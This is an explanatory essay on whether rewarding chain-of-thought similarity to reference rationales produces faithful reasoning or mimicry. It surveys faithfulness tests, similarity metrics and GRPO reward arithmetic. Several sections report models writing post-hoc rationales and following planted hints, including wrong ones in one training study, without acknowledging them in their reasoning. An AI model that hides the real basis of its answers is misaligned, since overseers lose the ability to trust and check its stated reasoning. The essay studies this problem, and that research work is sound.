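# Does rewarding similarity to reference rationales produce faithful reasoning or mimicry?

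## What it means for reasoning to be faithful, correct or imitative

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer a question. This often improves the answer, and it gives people something to inspect when they want to know why the model gave it. Some researchers now train models by comparing this reasoning with an explanation prepared in advance and giving a higher score the more similar the two are. The dispute is over whether this training makes the reasoning a truer account of how the model reaches its answers, or only makes it resemble a good explanation.

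Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards*, trained small models in this way to answer questions about charts. One chart shows how many US adults use each of several social media apps, and the question is how many apps it mentions. The trained model correctly answered 11, after writing the chart type, a data table with a column for each app, and six numbered steps. The second step lists eleven names, from YouTube to BeReal. The other five announce a count, confirm the total, check the legend and restate the total.

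The written reasoning is tidy, but it doesn't show how the model got 11. The text would look the same whether the model counted the names in its second step, counted the columns of the table it had already written, or got the number directly from the image and then wrote six steps to fit it.

### Four properties that come apart

A *rationale* is a written explanation of how an answer follows from a question. A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. A *reference rationale* is a rationale written by a person or another model and used as a training target.

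Sinha and colleagues got their reference rationales from a larger model with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour). They gave it each question with the correct answer and told it to gather the data, break the question into parts, calculate, and verify. The app-counting steps follow roughly that order. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes almost the same method for deliberately producing after-the-fact reasoning, in which a model is given the correct answer and asked for "clear, convincing step-by-step reasoning" that leads to it. A reference rationale written this way can be a good derivation without recording how any person or model reached the answer.

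Four properties of a model's reply need separate names. *Answer accuracy* is whether the final answer is right. *Step correctness* is whether each step of the chain of thought is true and follows from what precedes it. *Plausibility* is how convincing a rationale looks to a reader. *Faithfulness* is how closely the chain of thought reflects the computation that produced the answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged the field to distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which it often conflated, and pointed out that either can occur without the other.

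Any of the four can occur alone. The replies below are invented answers to the question "A shop sold 40 lamps in May and 25% more in June. How many did it sell in June?" The right answer is 50.

| The only property present | Chain of thought | Answer | Where the answer really came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer accuracy | "June has 30 days, and 40 plus 30 is about 50." | 50 | Memory of a nearly identical problem |
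| Step correctness | "25% of 40 is 10. 40 plus 10 is 50." | 65 | A note in the prompt suggesting 65 |
| Plausibility | "A rise of 25 on sales of 40 gives 65 lamps." | 65 | A note in the prompt suggesting 65 |
| Faithfulness | "65 looks like the kind of number these questions have as an answer." | 65 | Exactly that |

The correct steps in the table are unconvincing as an explanation because they lead to 50 and the answer is 65. The plausible chain is unfaithful here, but the same words would be faithful if they came from a different model that really did confuse 25% with 25 and added the two numbers. Faithfulness is a relation between the text and the computation, so it can't be determined from the text alone. An explanation can be faithful even when the answer is wrong, or unfaithful when the answer is right.

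Sinha and colleagues give an example of a rationale that is fluent but wrong. A model they had trained to copy rationales read a line on a chart as 14%, when the correct value was 21%, and then added verification steps that confirmed the 14%. The reasoning is plausible but includes a false step. It might still be faithful, if the misreading led to the answer. The verification steps are more suspicious, because a second look at the chart should have exposed the error.

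Accuracy is easy to measure when the correct answer is known. Step correctness takes more work, but a checker can compare a stated value with the chart. For plausibility, *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) reports that most studies either ask people to rate explanations or compare the model's explanation with a human one. This complicates the evaluation of a *similarity reward*, a training reward that rises as the chain of thought comes to resemble the reference rationale, because closeness to a reference is very nearly the field's usual measure of plausibility.

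Jacovi and Goldberg argue that neither human judgment nor comparison with reference answers and explanations can measure faithfulness. People cannot judge whether an explanation matches a model's real process, because if they understood the process they would not need the explanation. The references encode what a person thinks the model *should* have done. This argument seems right, but it shows only that a rising similarity score is not itself evidence of greater faithfulness. Similarity training could still raise faithfulness as a side effect if the model came to rely on the steps it was trained to write.

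Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read leaves things out, so they call a strictly faithful one a "unicorn". It is more useful to ask how faithful a chain is for a given model and task.

The last term, *mimicry*, means reproducing the wording, layout or manner of a rationale without the answer depending on what it says. Resemblance alone is not mimicry, so if the chart model copied its six-step layout from the references but really did count the names in step two, it was not mimicking them. *Chart-RVR* (Sinha, Frunza and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the same method, describes a reward under which reasoning comes to "stylistically follow an algorithmic skeleton". This phrase could mean learning a procedure or learning a style.

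### What training rewards

The simplest way to teach a model to write rationales is *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains it to predict given texts token by token. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) describe this as adjusting the model's parameters θ to maximize the sum of log p_θ(y | x), where p_θ(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the target text y after input x. If y is a rationale followed by an answer, every token of the rationale contributes to this sum, including those in "Let us verify", but the formula does not measure whether the answer depends on the rationale.

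In *reinforcement learning*, by contrast, the model writes its own responses, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded responses more likely. An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer, while a *process reward* depends on the intermediate steps. In the chart work, one process reward compares the model's data table with the true table cell by cell. A similarity reward also scores the steps, but it measures how close they are to a reference text, not whether they are true.

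The chart models learned through *GRPO* (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares responses to the same prompt. The model writes four responses to each question, and the training program computes each response's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Sinha and colleagues divide by 1 instead if the standard deviation is less than 1. If the rewards were 5, 3, 2 and 2, the average would be 3 and the standard deviation about 1.22, so the advantages would be roughly +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Training would then make the first response more likely and the last two less likely. A cap on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from the starting model keep the changes moderate.

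Every token in a response shares that response's advantage. This matters for faithfulness because, under an outcome reward, a correct answer reinforces the whole chain of reasoning before it, including steps that contributed nothing to the answer. Sinha and colleagues raise a related objection, that a model rewarded only for its answer can guess or fit a fluent rationale to an answer it already has.

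*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports that a model's stated reasoning diverged from its behaviour under ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers attached hints to arithmetic problems and made 75% of the hints correct, so a model could score about 75% just by copying them. As training went on, the model followed wrong hints more and more often but seldom mentioned a hint in its chain of thought. This gives some support to the complaint about outcome rewards, but it doesn't show whether a similarity reward would solve the problem.

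### How researchers test for faithfulness

Reading a chain of thought is not enough to tell whether it is faithful, so researchers use *intervention tests*, which change the chain or the input and check whether the answer changes accordingly. Many of the standard tests come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023). They sampled 100 chains of thought per question from a 175-billion-parameter model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Most chains were three to six sentences long.

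The experimenter cuts the chain of reasoning short, asks for an answer at once, and records whether it matches the answer given after the full chain. If the model gives the same answer at every cut from the first sentence onwards, it probably wrote the later sentences after its answer was fixed. Lanham and colleagues call this *post-hoc* reasoning.

To illustrate the test with invented numbers, suppose a model writes four-sentence chains for 100 questions. With no chain, it gives its final answer on 40 of them. This rises to 50 after one sentence, 60 after two, 90 after three and, by definition, 100 after all four. The shortfalls from 100 are therefore 60, 50, 40, 10 and 0. Plotting them against the fraction of the chain shown and joining the points with straight lines gives an average shortfall of 32.5%, or 0.325. This average is the "area over the curve", and a higher value means that the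 answer depended more on the chain. A model that gave its final answer on 96, 97, 98, 99 and 100 questions at the same five points would score 0.02.

Lanham and colleagues' scores for how much answers depended on the reasoning ranged from 0.44 on algebra word problems to 0.02 on easy school science questions. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems and less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. The scores had little to do with how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, the reasoning raised accuracy by about one percentage point, yet the answers depended on it more than they did on any other task except algebra.

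On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did, probably because a more capable model can answer more questions without writing out its reasoning. If so, a faithfulness result from a small model on a hard task may not hold for a large model on the same task.

The truncation test has two limitations. First, a post-hoc chain can still be accurate, because a model might work through the same steps internally before writing them down. Second, the answer may depend on the chain only in a shallow way. Suppose that agreement in the invented example stayed at 40 until the fourth sentence, which read "So the answer is C." The score would rise from 0.325 to 0.525, even though the first three sentences did not change the model's answer.

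Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answer changes when a mistake is inserted into its chain of thought. In one problem, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model's original chain multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. When the experimenters changed 24% to 20% in the chain and let the model continue, it calculated 6%, found no such option, and chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly nearer. This test ranked tasks by how much the answer depended on the chain in almost the same order as the truncation test did.

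If a mistake inserted into the chain doesn't change the answer, the result is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the chain, or it may have used the chain and corrected the mistake. A changed answer shows that the model uses the chain, but the original chain may still have omitted other factors that influenced the answer.

A model could hide useful information in its choice of words, so that its chain of thought improves the answer in ways a reader can't see. Lanham and colleagues tested this by having the model reword the beginning of each chain without seeing the question, then continue from the reworded text with the question restored. Accuracy barely changed. They also replaced whole chains with rows of dots to test whether extra room for computation helped, and found no gain. These results are evidence against two kinds of hidden reasoning in one 2023 model. However, a chain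 that omits the real reason for an answer would still pass the paraphrase test, because the paraphrase would omit it too.

Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to observe the model's internal process. Each of their tests can rule out one way that reasoning could be unfaithful, but passing all of them would not establish that the reasoning is faithful.

**Planting a hint** tests whether the chain omits something that influenced the answer. The experimenter adds a cue to the question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and finds the cases where the model switches to the suggested answer. The score is the share of those cases in which the chain includes the hint as a reason for the answer. Unlike the other tests, this one lets the experimenter know at least one thing that influenced the answer.

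In the broadest recent study, *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, using written hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and was only weakly related to model size. The type of hint mattered more. Chains acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged a claim that the model had given the hinted answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time.

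These figures are higher than those in earlier work. Young cites a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues that found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, whereas Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. The increase is not good evidence of progress, because Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since, and the standard for acknowledgement was probably looser. Results also vary greatly with the judge, even within Young's study. A different procedure for classifying the same 10,276 cases gave 82.6% overall, and for the professor's opinion, the two procedures gave 53.9% and 97.3%. A comparison between training methods therefore means little unless the hints and the judge stay fixed.

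*CRoS* (2026) tightens the test by using only questions the model answers correctly without the hint, and by making them open-ended so that the model is less likely to land on the suggested answer by chance. But the test still covers only one planted influence, and a chain that credits the professor may omit every other influence. A high score may also come from a wrapper rather than the model itself. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) proves that a wrapper around a model achieves a perfect score if responses are deterministic and a second model correctly detects whether the explanation credits the hint.

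**Predicting answers to altered questions.** If a chain describes how the model decides, a reader should be able to use it to predict what the model will do next. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss a version called *forward simulation*, in which people try to predict the model's decision from the input and the explanation. Pres and colleagues give a stricter version, which changes the factor that the chain presents as decisive and checks whether the answer changes as the chain implies. In the chart example, this would mean erasing BeReal and asking again. A model that counts the names should now answer 10. If it still answers 11, the six steps did not describe what it was doing.

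A correct prediction doesn't show that the chain helped, because anyone who can count would predict 10 without reading it. The experimenter therefore has to measure how much the chain improves the reader's predictions. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that models can change their answers over a missing comma, that identical inputs can produce different outputs, and that artificial edits can trigger unusual behaviour. A single failed prediction may reflect any of these. Repeated runs and harmless control edits, such as erasing a decorative border instead of an app, would help to separate these causes.

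Researchers who agree about all these tests can still hold one of three main positions on similarity rewards. The first is that matching references improves reasoning, because a model rewarded for following a sound procedure learns to gather the right evidence and use it in the right order. The second is that matching references teaches mimicry, because a model can earn the reward by copying the reference's style while reaching its answers some other way. The third is that faithfulness must be rewarded directly, by scoring whether the answer depends on the chain of thought or whether the chain correctly predicts the model's behaviour.

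## How similarity to a reference becomes a reward

Systems that reward similarity to a reference share a basic method, though the details vary. A person, or more often a model, writes the references. The designers then decide which part of a reply to compare with the reference, how to score the similarity, and how much weight to give that score relative to a correct answer. Those decisions determine how much reward a model can get without reasoning as the reference does.

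### Where the references come from

References rarely come from humans. In *Shaping Explanations*, Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025) used tutors' step-by-step explanations as references to train a model to explain questions from the Italian medical school entrance exam.

More often, a larger model writes the rationales. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) uses solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 from a set of 1,000 difficult questions. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (Kansal and Jha, 2026) uses reasoning by Gemini 2.5 Pro for medical questions. The larger model that wrote the rationales for Sinha and colleagues also supplied the chart types and data tables that their other rewards treat as correct.

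In two systems, the model that wrote the reference rationale worked from another model's description of a recording or photograph, without access to the original. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Audio-DeepThinker*, trained a model to answer questions about sound recordings, using references that DeepSeek V3.1 wrote from the description, the question and the answer. Zhang, Ye and Zheng (2025), in *Towards Omnidirectional Reasoning with 360-R1*, used a similar method for panoramic photographs of rooms, with DeepSeek R1 writing the references. If the description is wrong, the reference repeats the mistake, and a model in training that interpreted the recording or photograph correctly loses reward for disagreeing.

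Zhang and colleagues tried to filter out bad references by comparing the outputs of two versions of the same vision model, one fine-tuned and one not. They accepted a reference when the two outputs agreed closely enough, and people then corrected the few remaining cases. Such agreement is weak evidence that a reference is correct, since both versions may make the same error.

### What the reward compares

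The simplest option is to compare the whole chain of thought with the whole reference. Kansal and Jha did this in one of the rewards they tried. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also did it in *LambdaPO*, where they trained small models on mathematics problems.

Sinha and colleagues split the reasoning chain in two. Each of the opening steps, where the model should be gathering data from the chart, is compared with the reference step of the same number, and the reward averages those similarities. The remaining steps are scored as one block, so the total runs from 0 to 2. Matching steps by number makes the reward sensitive to how a model divides up its work. If a model reads two values in its first step and the reference takes two steps to read them, the model's later steps will be misaligned even if every value is right.

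Deng, Hsu and colleagues left the model's reasoning out of the comparison. They split each expert solution into steps, which they call actions. A four-step solution gives three exercises, in which the model writes the first step from the problem alone, the second given the first, and the third given the first two. Each time, the model reasons privately before writing the step, and only the step is scored for similarity to the expert's. The aim was to let the model develop its own way of thinking while its visible steps followed the expert's. This removes any direct pressure on the private reasoning to sound like the reference, but the reward also doesn't measure whether that reasoning led to the step.

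The medical exam model has a similar division. It thinks inside a marked block, then writes an explanation for the student. Pappone and colleagues compared only the explanation with the tutor's, and rewarded the thinking block just for not being empty. A high similarity score therefore applies only to the explanation, which may have little to do with how the model chose its answer.

### Counting shared words

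The cheapest scores count words that the two texts have in common. *Jaccard similarity* treats each text as a set of distinct words, A and B, and divides the number they share by the number that appear in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Kansal and Jha used it, multiplied by a penalty for repetition, as one of several candidate rewards before settling on a different one.

*ROUGE-L*, which Yuan and colleagues used, takes word order into account. It finds the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. If that list has L words, the candidate has m and the reference has n, then precision is L/m, recall is L/n, and the usual combination of the two, the F1 score, simplifies to:

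ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

The score that Deng, Hsu and colleagues applied to their steps looks for unbroken runs. It finds the longest run that both texts contain, then searches for further runs to the left and right of it. M is the total length of these runs and T is the combined length of the two texts:

R = 2M / T

A reply in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

The reference in this example is the eleven words "revenue rose from 40 to 50 so growth is 25 percent". Four invented candidates illustrate how the scores behave.

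| Candidate | Sound reasoning? | Jaccard | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "revenue rose from 50 to 40 so growth is 25 percent" | No, the figures are swapped | 1 | 9/11 ≈ 0.82 |
| "revenue rose from 40 to 50 so growth is not 25 percent" | No, the conclusion is denied | 11/12 ≈ 0.92 | 22/23 ≈ 0.96 |
| "growth is 25 percent so revenue rose from 40 to 50" | No, the inference runs backwards | 1 | 6/11 ≈ 0.55 |
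| "the increase is 10 on a base of 40 which is one quarter" | Yes | 2/21 ≈ 0.10 | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 |

Swapping 40 and 50 makes the sentence false but leaves the set of words unchanged, so Jaccard similarity stays at its maximum. ROUGE-L falls only to 9/11, because two of the three words in "40 to 50" no longer match in order. The valid alternative has 12 distinct words and the reference has 11. They share only "is" and "40", which leaves 21 distinct words in total and a Jaccard score of 2/21.

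When applied to words, the matching-blocks formula gives the same values as ROUGE-L for all four candidates. However, the Python tool that Deng, Hsu and colleagues used compares characters when given plain text. The swap changes two of 50 characters, so the false sentence would score 2 × 48 / 100, or 0.96.

Yuan and colleagues chose ROUGE-L because they thought it captured the order of steps in a deduction as well as the vocabulary. The third candidate gives this some support, since swapping the premise and conclusion changes its ROUGE-L score. But a flat denial of the conclusion still scores 0.96. They report that adding this reward improved results on AIME, a mathematics competition, but AIME measures only final answers, so the improvement doesn't show how the reasoning changed.

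These examples understate the value of word overlap a little. The model isn't shown the reference during training, so to score well it has to produce "40", "50" and "25" itself, which usually takes some understanding of the problem. Kansal and Jha likewise say that their own Jaccard reward encourages the model to mention the right medical entities, but does not check whether the connections between those entities are logically valid.

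### Comparing embeddings

Designers who want credit for paraphrase turn to *embeddings*. A trained model called an encoder converts each text into a long list of numbers, or vector, in such a way that related texts get vectors pointing in similar directions. *Cosine similarity* measures the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine of two embedding vectors equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Sinha and colleagues used a small encoder, MiniLM-L6-v2, and rescaled the cosine to s = (1 + cos) / 2, so a cosine of 0 still gives a score of 0.5.

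In practice, almost any two pieces of reasoning about the same problem score high. *Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of which sentences in a chain of thought matter, used the same encoder to compare sentences with newly generated replacements and found a median cosine of 0.8. That becomes 0.9 after rescaling, so a tenth of the range separates a typical replacement from a perfect copy.

Pappone and colleagues ran into the same crowding and corrected for it. They calculated an average embedding from a sample of texts in their dataset, subtracted each candidate's closeness to that average, and multiplied the difference by 4:

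R = 4 × [cos(candidate, reference) − cos(candidate, average)]

In principle, the subtraction cancels credit for features all the explanations share, such as a teacherly tone. This seems a sensible partial safeguard against mimicry, though it would not cancel credit for copying the style of one particular reference.

Pappone and colleagues also compared three versions of the reward by having external judge models choose between pairs of explanations, then converting the results to Elo ratings, as in chess. Embedding similarity reached 1554, ROUGE-L 1507 and a reward from a judge model 1481, against 1467 for the baseline. On the usual Elo scale, the lead over ROUGE-L corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons. The choice of reward changed how the explanations read, but answer accuracy was almost the same under all three, at 58%. Pappone and colleagues describe the improvement in explanations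 as better "faithfulness", but their judges rated soundness, clarity, completeness and focus, which concern plausibility and, at best, step correctness.

### What embeddings miss

An embedding reward is only as good as its encoder's sensitivity to the small changes that turn sound reasoning into nonsense. Researchers have measured how encoders respond to several such changes.

Sentence encoders can rate a sentence and its negation as highly similar. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example from one encoder, using a long sentence which states that additional grant funding "may be available". Changing the phrase to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. Larger comparisons found similar problems. *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (2023) found that encoders trained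 on all the available sentence-pair data were insensitive to negation, and that a very small relative of the MiniLM encoder rated negated sentences as closer to the original than sentences with a synonym substituted. In a small biomedical test, *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021) found that every model gave negated pairs a higher average similarity than pairs experts had judged to mean nearly the same thing. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) reports that the problem persists in two recent families of audio-language encoders, which place a negated query at least as close to its affirmative version as to a paraphrase.

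Similarity scores can miss negation partly because of how similarity is defined. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that semantic similarity is usually defined mainly by topic. "Growth is 25 percent" and "growth is not 25 percent" have the same topic. Treating them as similar may be fine for a search engine, but it is a serious defect in a reward for reasoning.

This insensitivity to negation can be reduced. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) retrained a standard encoder to separate negated sentences from paraphrases, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.72 with human ratings on its test set. The choice of architecture also helps. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025), models that embed the two texts separately did poorly on every type of negation, with one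 exception, while nearly all the models that read both texts together did well.

*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 13 encoders could distinguish answers that differed only in a number. Each question, such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", came with a right and a wrong answer, say 20% and 5%. An encoder passed if it placed the question closer to the right answer. Average accuracy across all number formats was 54%, where chance is 50%. MiniLM-L6, the encoder in the chart reward, scored 50.6% on the main set of 1,000 questions. Encoders built from large language models did better in some formats, and one reached 74% on simple decimals.

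That task is harder than the one a reward has to perform. It requires an encoder to represent that 20 exceeds 15, whereas a reward only has to detect that the candidate wrote 20 and the reference 25. Any change to the text will usually lower the cosine a little, but the size of the drop is only loosely related to the size of the mistake. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 encoders on physical quantities and found that, on average, they ranked distances between measurements correctly 68% of the time. Two popular models placed "2.5 meters" closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", presumably because of the shared ".5". In most of the 24, similarity tracked the spelling of the expressions more closely than their size. MiniLM-L6 and BGE-M3, the encoder in Audio-DeepThinker, were exceptions, but both ranked only about 70% of pairs correctly.

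**Reordered steps.** The evidence on reordering is more mixed. *Out of Order* (2020) shuffled the words of one sentence in each pair and found that models trained to judge similarity kept over 83% of their correct verdicts on one dataset. *SenTest* (2023) also found considerable similarity between sentences and their shuffled versions. Encoders built from large language models appear to respond more to order. *ReverseEOL* (2026) measured the similarity between sets of embeddings using CKA and got 0.67 to 0.71 after shuffling or reversing the text, compared with above 0.90 when only the prompt changed.

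Those tests reorder words, but the order of whole steps is closer to what matters for reasoning. *The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025) shuffled logical steps and examined the internal representations of a small language model, Qwen3 0.6B. Plain similarity between representations stayed high, but similarity between the changes from one step to the next fell sharply. This suggests that a reward could detect disordered steps by comparing those changes instead of the representations themselves. The chart reward provides a cruder check on order by comparing the opening steps one by one, but it has no such check for the rest of the chain.

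Input length may also limit what the reward measures. In *Thought Anchors*, MiniLM-L6-v2 processed at most 256 tokens. If Sinha and colleagues used the same limit, any part of the final block beyond it had no effect on the reward. Their replies could run to 768 tokens, including the data table, so only the longer ones would be affected.

### Asking another model to judge

A judge model reads the candidate and the reference together and returns a number, so the swapped figures in the revenue example should not fool it. Zhang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to score the similarity of the two pieces of reasoning from 0 to 1, with instructions meant to tolerate different wording and penalize different logic. He and colleagues averaged a judge's score with the embedding cosine:

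R = ½ × judge(candidate, reference) + ½ × cos(candidate, reference)

They later dropped the cosine because it penalized chains that reached the answer by an equally valid route, like the last candidate in the table. Their judge may not fully solve this problem, since one of its four criteria is whether the candidate follows the same strategy as the reference. The other three are the logical path, the coverage of key steps and the depth of analysis.

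On the panoramic image benchmark, DeepSeek as judge separated a weak model from a strong one more clearly than BERTScore, which matches words by their embeddings. BERTScore gave the reasoning of a weak 1.3-billion-parameter model 0.82 and that of a much stronger 7-billion-parameter model 0.84, while DeepSeek gave them 0.11 and 0.46. After Zhang and colleagues trained the stronger model with their reward, its reasoning score rose from 0.464 to 0.485 with DeepSeek as judge and by 4.6 points with a Qwen model as judge.

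The DeepSeek figure is hard to interpret because a DeepSeek model also supplied the training reward. The larger gain under Qwen is some evidence that the model did not merely learn to score well with one judge. But in shorter training runs, moving some of the reward from the answer to the reasoning raised the overall score given by DeepSeek from 0.510 to 0.517 and lowered the score given by Qwen from 0.450 to 0.430.

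Do resemblance scores detect errors in whole chains of reasoning, as opposed to single sentences? *ROSCOE* (2022) introduced a set of measures designed for step-by-step reasoning and found that they outperformed older scores based on word overlap and semantic similarity, on both artificial errors and errors labelled by people. *ReCEval* (2023) sets out a clean way to run such a test. Each chain has a label E for whether it contains a given type of error and a score S from the metric, and the test calculates Somers' D:

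D = τ(E, S) / τ(E, E)

τ is Kendall's rank correlation, which measures how well two orderings agree. D is 0 if the score does not tend to separate flawed chains from sound ones, and 1 or −1 if it separates them perfectly. However, *ReCEval* uses ROUGE-2 and BERTScore to compare the chain with the problem, not with a reference solution. A more direct test of a similarity reward would corrupt one step of a reference rationale and check whether this lowers the score more than a valid rewrite does.

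Even a judge that passed such a test would be measuring step correctness, and a post-hoc chain could still earn full marks.

### Adding the score to other rewards

Similarity is rarely the only reward. Sinha and colleagues award up to 3 points for format, length and a correct answer, up to 3 for the chart type and table, and up to 2 for similarity, with adjustable weights on the last two groups. If both weights were 1, a correct answer would be worth one point out of eight. Zhang and colleagues give format a weight of 0.1 and the reasoning and answer 0.45 each, and the judge scores both the reasoning and the answer. Pappone and colleagues add similarity to one point each for the right answer, the right format and a non-empty thinking block.

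These weights can mislead because the training method, GRPO, uses the differences between rewards within a group of responses. Suppose a model answers a question four times, all incorrectly, and the responses earn similarity scores of 0.90, 0.88, 0.86 and 0.84, with all other rewards equal. The average is 0.87 and the standard deviation is about 0.022. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

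Scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 would have produced the same four advantages, because the division removes the size of the gaps. A slight difference in resemblance therefore determines the whole update, and training makes the first wrong response considerably more likely. Neighbouring scores here differ by 0.02, the same margin by which the negated sentence about grants outscored the harmless rewording.

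Sinha and colleagues avoid this by never dividing by less than 1. The advantages in the example become +0.03, +0.01, −0.01 and −0.03, about 45 times smaller. Suppose the fourth response had been right and earned an extra point. With the ordinary divisor, its advantage would be +1.73, not much bigger than the +1.34 that the first response got for resemblance alone. With a divisor of 1, its advantage would be +0.72, compared with the first response's +0.03. With this change, correctness counts for far more than small differences in resemblance, although small pushes in the same direction can still add up over thousands of questions.

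Other designs deal with part of the problem. Deng, Hsu and colleagues discard any group whose scores have almost no spread. That removes the emptiest comparisons, but whether it would remove this one depends on the threshold, and the groups that survive still go through the usual division. Yuan and colleagues replace the group average with comparisons between pairs:

Aᵢ = [1 / (G − 1)] × Σ (Rᵢ − Rⱼ) × σ((sᵢ − sⱼ) / τ)

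The sum runs over the other responses j in a group of G. R is the reward, s is the log-probability the model gives the response, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and τ here controls how sharply σ responds. If the model gave all four wrong responses the same probability, σ would be ½ for every pair, and the first response's advantage would be only 0.02. The algorithm can optionally normalize the advantages across the group, which would enlarge that advantage again.

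He and colleagues take the most direct precaution and count similarity only when the answer is right. If all four answers are wrong, each gets a reward of 0 and the example produces no update. If only the two responses least similar to the reference are right, they get 1.86 and 1.84 and the others get 0. The advantages are then about +1.01, +0.99, −1 and −1, so they depend almost entirely on correctness.

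The gate matters even more because He and colleagues normalize the rewards separately before adding them. Without it, the fourth response in the earlier group, the only correct one, would get an advantage of +1.73 for correctness and −1.34 for similarity, a total of +0.39. The first response, wrong but closest to the reference, would get −0.58 and +1.34, a total of +0.76, so training would favour the wrong answer.

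When all four answers are right, though, the gate is open for every response and the rewards are 1.90, 1.88, 1.86 and 1.84. Subtracting the average cancels the extra point, so the advantages are once more +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. As a model improves, more of its groups will have all answers right, and only similarity to the reference will distinguish the responses in them. The second stage of Audio-DeepThinker's training uses harder questions, where such groups should be rarer, and rewards reasoning using only the judge's score, so any ranking among right answers then depends on the judge.

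## The case that matching references improves reasoning

Researchers who reward similarity to a reference usually start by criticizing outcome rewards. A model rewarded only for its final answer learns nothing from a question it always gets wrong, and when it gets one right, it receives the same reward for sound reasoning as for a lucky guess. These researchers think a reference rationale helps with both problems because it gives every attempt a score and steers the model towards the evidence that a good solution uses.

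### What outcome rewards miss

Deng and colleagues studied problems that a small model almost never solves. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and writes eight responses to it, the number they used, all eight will be wrong about 92% of the time. Under a right-or-wrong reward, all eight then get the same score, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Similarity scores will usually still differ among eight wrong responses, so training can favour the ones that got furthest. Yuan and colleagues similarly point out that a right-or-wrong reward gives a good attempt that fails at the last step the same score as a complete fabrication.

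A different problem is that some right answers come from guesses and after-the-fact rationales, which Sinha and colleagues object to. Guessing is easy on ChartFC, one of their three training sets, because every answer is yes or no. To address this, they reward reasoning that cites intermediate quantities and performs the appropriate operations on them. They don't think supervised fine-tuning can do this, because it teaches a model to reproduce the reference token by token, including patterns specific to one dataset. Under a similarity reward, the model writes its own reasoning, which only has to be close to the reference.

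Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested part of this complaint. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with outcome rewards on 40 reasoning tasks, and measured how much its answers depended on its chain of thought before and after. Their measure, *causal importance of reasoning* (CIR), is a finer version of the truncation test. It cuts the chain after every token and compares pₖ, the probability of the final answer after k tokens, with p_T, its probability after all T tokens:

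CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the answer's probability stayed at 0.25 until the end of a long chain and then jumped to 0.95, CIR would be about 0.29 with natural logarithms, or 0.42 with base-2 logarithms.

CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 tasks it ended below 0.1. Yu and colleagues also scored whether an outside model reached the same answer from the chain alone as it did from the chain and the question together. They then trained models to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, these models were about five percentage points more accurate on average than the models that reasoned. On tasks where either score was high, the models that reasoned were 18 points more accurate.

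Outcome rewards often leave a model writing reasoning that it doesn't need. On a geometry task, however, CIR rose, and the model wrote out slopes and line equations that its answers depended on.

### How written steps could carry the answer

The case for matching references has to explain how copying a reference could make reasoning more faithful, because reasons to distrust outcome rewards don't by themselves justify trusting references.

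One candidate comes from the way language models write. A model produces one token at a time, and each token depends on the input x and on every token already written:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

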